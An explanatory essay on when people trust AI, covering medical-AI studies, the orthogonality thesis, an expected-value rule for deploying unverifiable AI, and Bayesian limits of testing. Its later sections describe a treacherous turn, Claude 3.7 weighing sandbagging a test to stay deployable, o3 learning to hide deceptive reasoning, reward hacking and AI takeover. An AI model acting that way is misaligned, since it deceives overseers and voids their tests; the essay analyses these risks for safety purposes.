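# Would Humans Trust a Highly Intelligent AI? How Trust in Autonomous Systems Is Built and Withdrawn

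## What it means to trust a machine

Trust in automation is the study of when people let machines act or decide for them and when they refuse. It began with equipment such as autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, which operators were meant to use when it worked and take over from when it did not. Researchers have since applied the field's terms to artificial intelligence, including systems that beat trained people at parts of their own work. These systems raise the question of whether doing a job better than people is enough to earn their trust.

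On 30 April 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which a preview version of o1, a language model from OpenAI, diagnosed patients from real hospital records and did better than practising doctors, as Smithsonian Magazine reported. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and the doctors in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked only from written records, and Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, cautions that the results do not suggest such systems are ready to practise. But the model was already old when the study appeared, since Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues had posted the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), some sixteen months earlier. Newer models seem to have a wider lead. In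 *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a preprint covering about 150 primary-care cases, the model Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for its diagnostic workup (on an exploratory scale) and the physicians scored 66.9.

*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 people awaiting hip replacements in Berlin. Twelve talked to a doctor as usual, and for the other 24 the doctor typed their questions into ChatGPT and read the answers aloud. In all the groups, most patients said they would rather have a human clinician with less accurate information than a more accurate AI on its own. Age, education, anxiety and general attitude to AI made no detectable difference to this preference, though a study of 36 people could have detected only a large difference.

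Patients probably do care about ability, even though some are reluctant to use medical AI. In one experiment by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis by a human and 26% for one by a computer, with identical accuracy information, according to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*. The experimenters traced the reluctance to a worry that a machine would overlook what was unusual about the patient. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examined three of the experiments and found that the average answer favoured the machine in all six conditions where it had the better record (from 4.64 to 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 for indifference). Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied in *Resistance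 to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always refuse medical AI, only that dislike of it is one thing people weigh along with cost and performance.

Pezzo and Beckstead seem right on the narrow point that people preferred the machine when told plainly that it was better. But they also concede that the same advantage helped a human provider more than a machine, so people's preferences depend on something besides ability as well.

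### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and compliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust is therefore relevant only when the outcome is uncertain and the person trusting the agent is vulnerable, meaning that they have something to lose.

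Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while other writers define it as a willingness to take a risk or as the risky act itself. Lee and See want to separate the steps that lead to a person using a machine. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Anyone who defines trust as use will mistake the effects of workload or of the operator's self-confidence for effects of trust.

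Trustworthiness belongs to the system. It consists of the qualities that would justify trusting the system, whether or not anyone does. Reliance is behaviour: letting a system do a task or settle a decision, with or without trust. Compliance is doing what a system tells or asks one to do. All four often occur together, but each can turn up alone:

- A pilot has complete faith in an autopilot that, unknown to her, has a fault. Trouble comes so fast that she has no time to switch it on. She trusts a machine that does not deserve it, and she neither relies on it nor obeys it. (Lee and See give lack of time as one reason why operators leave off automation that they trust.)
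- A paper mill installs a sound automatic controller. The operators distrust it, switch it off and ignore its recommendations, so the mill has a trustworthy machine and nothing else. Lee and See cite real mills where operators rejected automated controllers.
- A man who thinks chatbots unreliable pastes his blood-test results into a bad one and asks what they mean, because it is free and his doctor has no appointment for three weeks. That is reliance without trust.
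- A faulty alarm keeps asking a nurse to press a button. She presses it because ward rules require it, and judges the patient's condition by her own examination. She complies, and leaves no decision to the alarm.

Reliance on distrusted chatbots may be common. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* cites a poll in which 17% of adults used chatbots at least monthly for health advice, and points to low price and constant access as reasons why a preference for human clinicians may not hold AI back. (The poll figure does not show how many of those users distrusted the answers.)

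Under a stricter definition of trust, nobody can trust a machine. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) notes that people rely on objects without feeling betrayed when the objects fail, whereas trust implies that the other party has intentions. The paper adds that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, and so come to trust them rather than just rely on them. Lee and See's definition avoids the dispute because it describes the person's attitude and makes no claim about what the machine is.

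### What trust rests on

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a paper about colleagues and managers, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reduced a long list of earlier proposals about what makes someone trustworthy to ability (skill in a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable). They point out in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has speakers winning belief through intelligence, character and goodwill.

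Lee and See describe trust in machines in terms of performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the operator can understand them. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers meant. Lee and See match the two lists as follows; the questions in the left-hand column are a paraphrase.

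| What a person wants to know | Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do the job? | Ability | Performance |
| Does it go about the job in an acceptable way? | Integrity | Process |
| Is it on my side? | Benevolence | Purpose |

The 67% against 55% result is evidence for only part of the top row, because ability is specific to a domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a technical expert whom a firm trusts with analysis but would not send to meet an important customer. Similarly, a model that reads records well may not be able to break bad news well.

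Their main argument that ability is not enough uses the example of a would-be mentor. The mentor knows the profession and the company and has good political sense, but this shows a junior employee only that the mentor could help. Even if the mentor also has a reputation for integrity, the employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake, because a mentor with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. Goodwill alone is not enough either, since a kind but incompetent mentor can ruin a career. Predictability is also insufficient, because employees won't bring bad news to a boss who reliably punishes them for it.

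Patients appear to care about whether people can follow an AI's reasoning, as well as about its accuracy. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries during 2023 for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). One question offered a choice between a highly accurate AI whose reasoning people could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. Of those who answered, 70.2% chose the one they could follow. The exact percentage means little, because the question didn't specify how much accuracy would be lost and the sample was whoever filled in a form at the hospital. Still, a majority that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients want only accuracy.

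The two lists match least well in the bottom row. Benevolence is the goodwill of the trusted party itself, while purpose, for Lee and See, comes from the designers. This difference hardly matters for a paper-mill controller, which has no aims of its own, but it matters a good deal for an AI that might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers or users intend. Knowing what the designers wanted would not tell the user what such an AI's goals are. Its performance would not reveal them either, if the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

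The basis of trust also affects how long it lasts. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one, and that it is sturdier when people understand an agent's motives than when they have only seen it perform reliably. People who trust a system only for its results may therefore stop trusting it quickly when the results turn bad.

### Calibration

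Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how capable it is. Suppose a system diagnoses 67 of every 100 cases correctly. A patient who expects 95 trusts it too much, and one who expects 30 trusts it too little. Lee and See add that trust should change when capability changes, which they call resolution, and that it should apply to the right function at the right time. A doctor might reasonably trust a program to spot fractures but distrust it on tumours.

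Over-reliance is using a system where it is likely to fail, and under-reliance is rejecting it where it would do better. Lee and See's example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-reliance is the paper-mill operators. Both errors depend on more than the machine's ability. A better navigation system fails less often, but a crew that never checks it will still miss the failures that occur.

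Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes trust as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which rules out a patient who trusts any system that sounds confident and happens to use a good one. The paper's larger objection is that measuring calibration requires a known correct answer. In its example, a hiker asks an AI which path is shorter, gets the correct answer, and takes that path in a storm. The path has no shelter, and she slips and injures her head. A score for calibrated trust would miss what went wrong, because the advice was accurate but the path's length was not the only thing that mattered. Many medical decisions are similar, since whether to have an operation at all depends partly on what the patient wants from life. People also have trouble finding out how much trust a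 system deserves when it outperforms everyone who might check it.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it or watching what they do. From more than 1,000 papers, Wischnewski and colleagues selected 96 on bringing people's trust into line with what a system could do. Many used questionnaires, which were sometimes well-tested scales and sometimes a single question. Others recorded choices, such as whether participants followed the machine's advice or how many tasks they handed over. A few tracked eye movements, heart signals or brain activity. How often a person checks a machine is also informative, because someone who keeps checking presumably has doubts about it.

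In one experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could either inspect each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images they should ideally delegate to an aid of a given reliability. For a given aid, delegating 18 images might count as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust.

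But a participant who hands over 18 images may just want less work. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people can rely on a machine for reasons other than trust, so questionnaires and behaviour can disagree without either being faulty. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of a machine's failures, while the comparison group caught 18.7%. One would have expected the complacent group to miss more. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

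Researchers who compare groups commonly show some participants a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and count trust as calibrated if the reliable system gets the higher rating. Participants could pass that test while overrating both systems. It is also hard to establish whether ability earns trust. Many of the questionnaires cover performance, process and purpose separately, but few researchers analyse them separately, and researchers cannot tell from a single trust score whether people doubt a machine's ability or its purpose. The settings are also narrow, since none of the 96 papers reported a field study and only two concerned medicine.

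### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

An AI's influence depends partly on which computers and bank accounts people connect it to, which decisions they leave to it, and which of its requests they carry out. If a very capable system were misaligned, over-reliance could let it do much more damage than it otherwise could. Well-placed distrust would give some protection, but it is less clear how much, because people also use and obey systems they do not trust, and a system able to break into computers would not need permission. Indiscriminate distrust can also do harm, as when a patient rejects an AI's diagnosis that is better than the alternative.

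## Why greater ability need not earn trust

Philosophers disagree about how much an AI's intelligence reveals about its goals. People deciding whether to use a system whose goals nobody can check also have to consider the risks, and how far a good record makes up for them.

### Intelligence and final goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition, an AI could plan far better than any human even if its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

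Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which ones engineers could easily build.

David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which lends some support to Bostrom's thesis. If Hume was right, an AI could have moral competence (knowing what is right) without moral motivation (any inclination to do it), just as a con man may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

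Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis, which excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He begins with scientists, whose characters have ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton) and worse. These are only anecdotes, and they are compatible with a modest correlation between intelligence and decency.

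His better argument involves an oracle, meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect the oracle to a much less intelligent AI with almost any goal, such as making paperclips. The less intelligent AI would ask which of its options led to the most paperclips and then take that option, so the pair would act as a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who thinks that great intelligence rules out such a goal must therefore think that nobody could build the oracle. A critic could reply that a wise enough oracle would refuse to answer, but this reply works only if nobody could build a system with the same forecasting skill and no scruples, and it is hard to see why that would be impossible.

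Other critics object to how people use the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that writers argue only that hostile AI is possible and then treat it as likely. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini make the related point in *Artificial Intelligence* that human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain the goals of real systems, so the important question is which goals those systems will actually have.

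This criticism seems right if someone is using the thesis to predict a disaster, but it weakens the argument about trust less. People who trust an AI because it is intelligent need a reason to think that intelligence and good goals go together. Armstrong tells designers only that intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

An AI's goals might also change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a powerful AI devoted to preserving ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it rewrites its own goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. The captive agrees because agreeing leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality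 Thesis* (2020) treats cases that depend on the environment in this way as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence in every environment. They don't refute a weak version, which says that each combination is possible in some environment. Either way, someone who had correctly identified an AI's goals might have to check again later.

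### The moral-realist reply

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a more intelligent agent might discover more of these truths and act on them, which would make its ability a reason to trust it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that humans and AI would have a decent chance of agreeing on values if moral truths were real in the way that mathematical truths are. It does not claim that they certainly would, because it remains open what the moral truths are and how anyone would discover them.

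Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals an agent already has. But they point out that superintelligence usually means outdoing humans in virtually every domain, including thinking about ethics. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them on ethical grounds and act on the new ones. Even a person brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see it as a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligent AI from doing the same.

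Häggström replies that the AI would need a standard for comparing goals, and would use its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to ecosystem preservation would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would usually be the one it already had. It could understand that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments and still not care. Bales and colleagues add that history seems to include people who threatened large parts of humanity and never went through the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

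Häggström concedes that his answer is partly circular. It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is exactly what his opponents doubt. But he points out that they need three claims to be true together:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Moral cognitivism, of a kind that lets any sufficiently intelligent agent learn what that morality is.
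- Moral internalism, of a kind that compels any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows that morality to act on it.

If moral realism and cognitivism are true, a highly intelligent AI would be morally competent, and if internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act morally. Philosophers dispute all three views. Häggström is sceptical that they are all true but thinks the combination deserves a probability above zero.

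Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because an agent could be superb at planning yet lack some faculty needed to grasp them. *the domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, argues instead that such moral facts would rule out a large part of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a mind can become extremely good at planning without also becoming good at ethics. Many humans are good at one and bad at the other, but this is weak evidence about minds far outside the human range.

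Even if the realists are right about all of this, a moral AI might not be one that a given person should trust, since trust in Lee and See's sense concerns help with that person's own goals. *Against Coercion* accepts that a genuinely moral AI would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Häggström discusses a more alarming case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. The AI would then have moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient at that, so it would kill everyone. A patient could also be sure that his AI doctor was brilliant and perfectly moral and still worry that it would give his place on the transplant list to someone else.

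### What an unverified AI costs its employer

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI would take control of the future. One is that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to be clear about their values or to predict what they will do in a given case. A slightly misaligned AI is worth less because it does the job less well. Even an AI with exactly the right values is worth less if its employer cannot verify them, because the employer has to allow for the chance that they are wrong. Grace adds that an AI may still be useful enough to be worth employing.

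She gives no formula, but a simple calculation makes the argument exact. Suppose that a human worker yields value H. An AI yields A if it is aligned and causes a loss of L if it is not, and the employer puts the probability of misalignment at p. The AI's expected value is (1 − p)A − pL. This is greater than H only if

p < (A − H) / (A + L).

The table shows what this means for a job where the human yields 100.

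| Value of an aligned AI (A) | Loss from a misaligned AI (L) | Use the AI only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 1.9% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 15.4% |

Suppose the employer thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI worth 150 is misaligned. Its expected value is then 0.95 × 150 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 92.5, so the employer picks the human. If the AI was in fact aligned, the employer has given up 50 because it had no way to check. Grace acknowledges that better performance could make up for the doubt. At the same 5%, the employer would just prefer an AI worth 158 to the human if the possible loss stayed at 1,000.

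Whether greater ability makes an AI more worth using therefore depends on how much the possible harm grows with it. If A doubles from 150 to 300, the AI's advantage over the human quadruples, from 50 to 200, so the employer can tolerate much more risk. The possible loss would have to grow much faster than the AI's usefulness, from 1,000 to more than 4,300, before the more capable AI needed a lower probability of misalignment than the weaker one.

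Harm may grow that fast in some jobs but not others. If a doctor checks the diagnoses a model suggests, the model can do only limited damage to any one patient, however well it diagnoses. An AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might have access to a hospital's drug orders and bank accounts. If it were misaligned, better planning could make it far more destructive. Employers can reduce L by restricting the agent's access, but this will often reduce A as well.

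The calculation treats misalignment as all or nothing, whereas Grace argues that small differences between an AI's values and a person's might be tolerable, as differences between people's values are. It also assumes that the employer cares only about the average result. A firm that could not survive a loss of 1,000 should insist on a lower p than the formula gives, while a firm whose competitors already use AI may feel it has to accept a higher one.

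### Why a good record may prove less for an abler system

Testing a system is an obvious way to bring p down, and it works well for ordinary machines because a faulty autopilot flies no better with an inspector on board. But Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently intelligent misaligned AI would have a reason to behave better under inspection. It might cooperate for as long as people could stop it, and reveal its real goals only once they no longer could. He called this the treacherous turn. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that behaving nicely in a controlled environment is useful to friendly and unfriendly AIs alike.

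*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the problem as one of trust and retells the story of King Lear. His two older daughters made elaborate speeches about their love for him and kept up the act only while it served them. The youngest refused to perform and said only that she loved him as a daughter should. Lear had set a test that the disloyal daughters could pass more easily than the loyal one.

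Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose that an aligned system passes every trial, that a misaligned one passes each trial with probability q, and that the trials are independent. If the probability of misalignment was p at the start, then after n clean trials it is

p × q^n / (p × q^n + 1 − p).

Suppose there is a 10% probability that a system is misaligned, and it then passes 20 trials in a row. If a misaligned system would pass each trial 95% of the time, the probability falls to 3.8%. If it would pass 99.9% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.8%, and reaching 3.8% would take about 1,025 clean trials.

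In the hiring example with the 4.3% limit, the same spotless record would therefore justify using the AI that hides its faults badly but not the one that hides them well. If A is 300 and L is 10,000, the limit falls to 1.9%, and the record would justify using neither. The employer would need 34 clean trials at a pass rate of 95%, or 1,724 at 99.9%.

More tests would eventually solve the problem if the trials were independent. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how badly that assumption can fail. A company begins with even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would write insecure code 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds of misalignment are less than 1 in 20,000. But this calculation holds only if the AI is not behaving strategically. If a misaligned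 AI could recognise every test and chose to write insecure code only in real use, it would pass all 1,000, and by Bayes' rule the odds would still be even.

A mixture of the two possibilities is probably more realistic. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of a clumsy misaligned system, which passes each trial 95% of the time, and a 5% chance of a perfect mimic, which always passes. Clean trials will gradually rule out the clumsy system but not the mimic, so the probability of misalignment cannot fall below 5.3%. If the highest acceptable probability is 4.3%, no amount of this kind of testing would make the AI worth using.

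Kovařík and colleagues describe an early sign of such reasoning in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7. The model had information that a high score on a biology test would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this was probably a test of ethical behaviour, and answered correctly. The answers were honest, but a tester who saw only them would have learned little about what the model would do when it did not suspect a test. The problem can also arise without planning. In an older experiment, researchers checked digital organisms for fast replication during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the other episodes.

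Testers can respond by making tests indistinguishable from real use. Kovařík and colleagues describe a simple game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and then decides whether to deploy another. If the AI cannot tell which copy it is, it cannot save its bad behaviour for deployment, so the test becomes informative again. But a more capable system will probably be better at telling tests from real use.

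In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher objects that the treacherous turn threatens to make all evidence of good behaviour worthless. He compares Bostrom with sceptical theists, who say that seemingly pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons humans cannot grasp. On Bostrom's view, an AI that looks benevolent may similarly have plans beyond human understanding. Danaher suspects that a principle this strong either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people another reason to worry.

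Danaher's complaint is fair against anyone who says that good behaviour proves nothing, because good behaviour is some evidence of alignment as long as a misaligned system would be less likely to show it than an aligned one. The worry is that this evidence gets weaker as systems get better at working out what their testers want to see.

### Evidence from internals, training and incentives

Besides testing a system, developers know how they trained it, can examine its internals, and may be able to influence what it stands to gain. Evidence from these sources is more useful the less likely a misaligned system is to produce it. For example, if an aligned system always passed a scan of its internals and a misaligned one passed half the time, a single pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 5.3%. Achieving the same reduction through testing would take nearly 700 clean trials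 if a misaligned system passed each trial 99.9% of the time.

Researchers do not seem able to settle the matter by inspecting the AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends assuming that nobody can inspect or list all the goals an AI learns under current techniques. Its reasons are that the necessary methods for interpreting a network's inner workings do not exist yet and that behavioural tests would be inadequate. It also calls for more theoretical research before anyone concludes that this will remain true. Partial inspection could still provide some evidence, but training can make that evidence unreliable. Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised its model o3 for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs and kept the undesirable behaviour.

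Knowing how a system was trained mainly affects the 10% that the example began with. Grace is fairly optimistic because image models have learned what human faces look like with few gross errors, and she thinks a model trained on human values might get those about as right. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real values could be almost anything. Bales and colleagues give less sinister examples of training gone wrong. A system rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another system learned to collect shields in a world with monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. People noticed both mistakes because the behaviour looked silly, but that would not help with a system that had learned the wrong goal and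 had reason to hide it.

Incentives might keep an AI cooperative even if its goals were bad. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses entities called A-corps, through which AIs could accumulate assets and spend them on their own goals. An AI that gained more from the existing order would have less to gain by going rogue, and other A-corps could restrain one that did. The danger, which the paper also discusses, is that A-corps would give a misaligned AI resources for a treacherous turn.

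Societies already use incentives to manage people. As Grace says, particularly evil humans mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. But she thinks incentives would probably keep a narrower range of values in check in more capable creatures. An AI that could get what it wanted without human cooperation would have little reason to preserve the arrangement, so incentives are also likely to become weaker evidence that an AI will behave well as its ability grows.

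### Whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it

Some philosophers would say that an employer who uses an AI on these terms relies on it but does not trust it. This stricter view of trust usually starts from Annette Baier's paper *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which tied trust to the other party's goodwill. Her example of mere reliance was Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed their trust. In 2020, Mark Ryan applied a similar distinction to AI, arguing that people can rely on it but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for its actions.

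*Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) defends the idea of trust in AI against several such objections. On the simplest theory Chen considers, people trust a machine if they think it likely enough to do what they need, which has the same form as the hiring rule. Sceptics reply that trust also involves expecting something of someone. People expect a colleague to keep her promise and hold her responsible if she doesn't, whereas they only predict that a computer will save their document. Other sceptics say that trust requires goodwill and machines have no will, or that technology is neutral and only its human users can be trustworthy. Chen also discusses the view that distrust should be the default, for example because algorithms used to predict reoffending have shown bias against marginalised groups. He has some sympathy with this view where AI makes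 injustice worse.

His main reply is that people increasingly build AI into their plans in ways that leave them vulnerable if it fails, so "mere reliance" is a less plausible description than it was in the 1990s. He admits that vulnerability is not enough to explain trust, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes but do not resent them. He therefore adds that an AI system, unlike a tornado, has states that are about things in the world, even if it borrows this property from its designers and users. He also mentions about 2,540 search results for recent academic work on trust and artificial agents.

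The search results show only that the subject is popular. The point about borrowed meaning isn't enough to make his case either, because a street map also gets its meaning from whoever drew it, and nobody expects goodwill from a map. If trust means what Baier meant by it, the sceptics are probably right, at least about machines with no aims of their own.

A treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well to gain access and then uses that access against the people who granted it, would be harder to classify. Such an AI would resemble a false friend more than a computer that lost a file. Kovařík and colleagues note that it would not need consciousness or real desires to do this; it would only need to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. Its users might reasonably feel betrayed even if it had never been capable of goodwill towards them.

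## Whether distrust would hold back an advanced AI

People who cannot check an AI's goals may refuse to give it money, access or authority. Whether their refusal would keep a very capable system from gaining power depends on how much the system needs from people and how many of them keep refusing.

### What an AI would need from people

Grace argues that people get most of their power from the society they live in and little from their own intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of the 21st century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. How much of his society's power Bob can use depends on things like whether he has a job and whether anyone listens to him. An AI's power would likewise depend on its affordances, the things society lets it do, and people could choose to grant it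 very few.

An AI without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. It might not earn anything, since it presumably wouldn't need wages to motivate it, and its owners would receive the proceeds of its work. A slightly superhuman AI also couldn't easily manage without society. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant scientist.

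Grace's evidence from ordinary life is weaker. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elephants do not rule gnats. But elephants have never tried to rule gnats, and clever people cannot make a thousand copies of themselves, as an AI might. Grace also limits her argument to AIs somewhat more capable than humans, and accepts that more powerful ones might eventually take control if nothing else changed.

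Even the world she describes, where distrust works, sounds precarious. AIs there own nothing, cannot vote and are distrusted everywhere, but they are very persuasive. People might give them power if moved by claims that they are an oppressed minority. The main protection is that most people understand the AIs' real goals, so distrust has to be well informed as well as common.

### Keeping control without trust

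Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more confident that people can stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt this, so they concentrate on giving such systems good goals.

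They argue in part that a system may be capable of a task and still fail at it too often to be useful. The program AlphaZero learned to play games like chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers could expand their trials only slowly. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

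Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to let an AI make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This gradual approach is a good defence against a system that takes orders too literally, but it does little against one that behaves well in order to be given more important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and point out that testers can use AI to detect it and can look inside the system. These methods will work only if they improve as fast as the systems do, and it is far from clear that they will.

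Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to control AI for commercial reasons, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their main example is again self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, has the best safety record and has done well in the market. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They think safety helped cause success, though a handful of companies is weak evidence. A crash is also much easier to trace to a faulty product than many other harms are. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act.

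Where markets fail, they want regulation and engineering controls, such as audits, automatic cut-offs, and rules that give each system only the access its task requires. They don't want a human to approve every decision, since the human would end up approving decisions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful rival. None of this requires people to distrust AI in particular. A bank limits what each clerk can sign for without suspecting any of them, and it could treat an AI the same way.

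### Competitors who adopt a system they distrust

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect competition to weaken such limits. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, a company that insists on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. States face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence.

The hiring rule shows how this can happen without any increase in trust. With a human worth 100, an AI worth 150 and a possible loss of 1,000, the limit on the probability of misalignment was 4.3%. Now suppose that rivals adopt the AI and undercut the firm, so that a human worker brings in only 50. The limit rises to 8.7%. If human workers can no longer bring in anything, it rises to 13%. An employer who puts the probability at 10% would then use the AI, while thinking it exactly as dangerous as before. (The example assumes that competition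 leaves the AI's own value at 150, which is generous to the AI.)

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long raced to cut corners on safety and that governments know how to stop them. Such races occurred in garment factories, steamboats, mines and early aviation because companies could leave other people to bear the losses from accidents. In the hiring example, an employer who bears only 100 of the 1,000 loss can accept up to a 20% chance of misalignment, even without competition. If a regulator makes the employer pay the full amount, the limit returns to 4.3%.

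This seems right for harms that are frequent and easy to trace. It is less reassuring about an AI whose first harm is a very large one, because the regulator has nothing to penalise beforehand and may not be able to collect a penalty afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a company could be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may find it hardest to hold back while a rival goes ahead.

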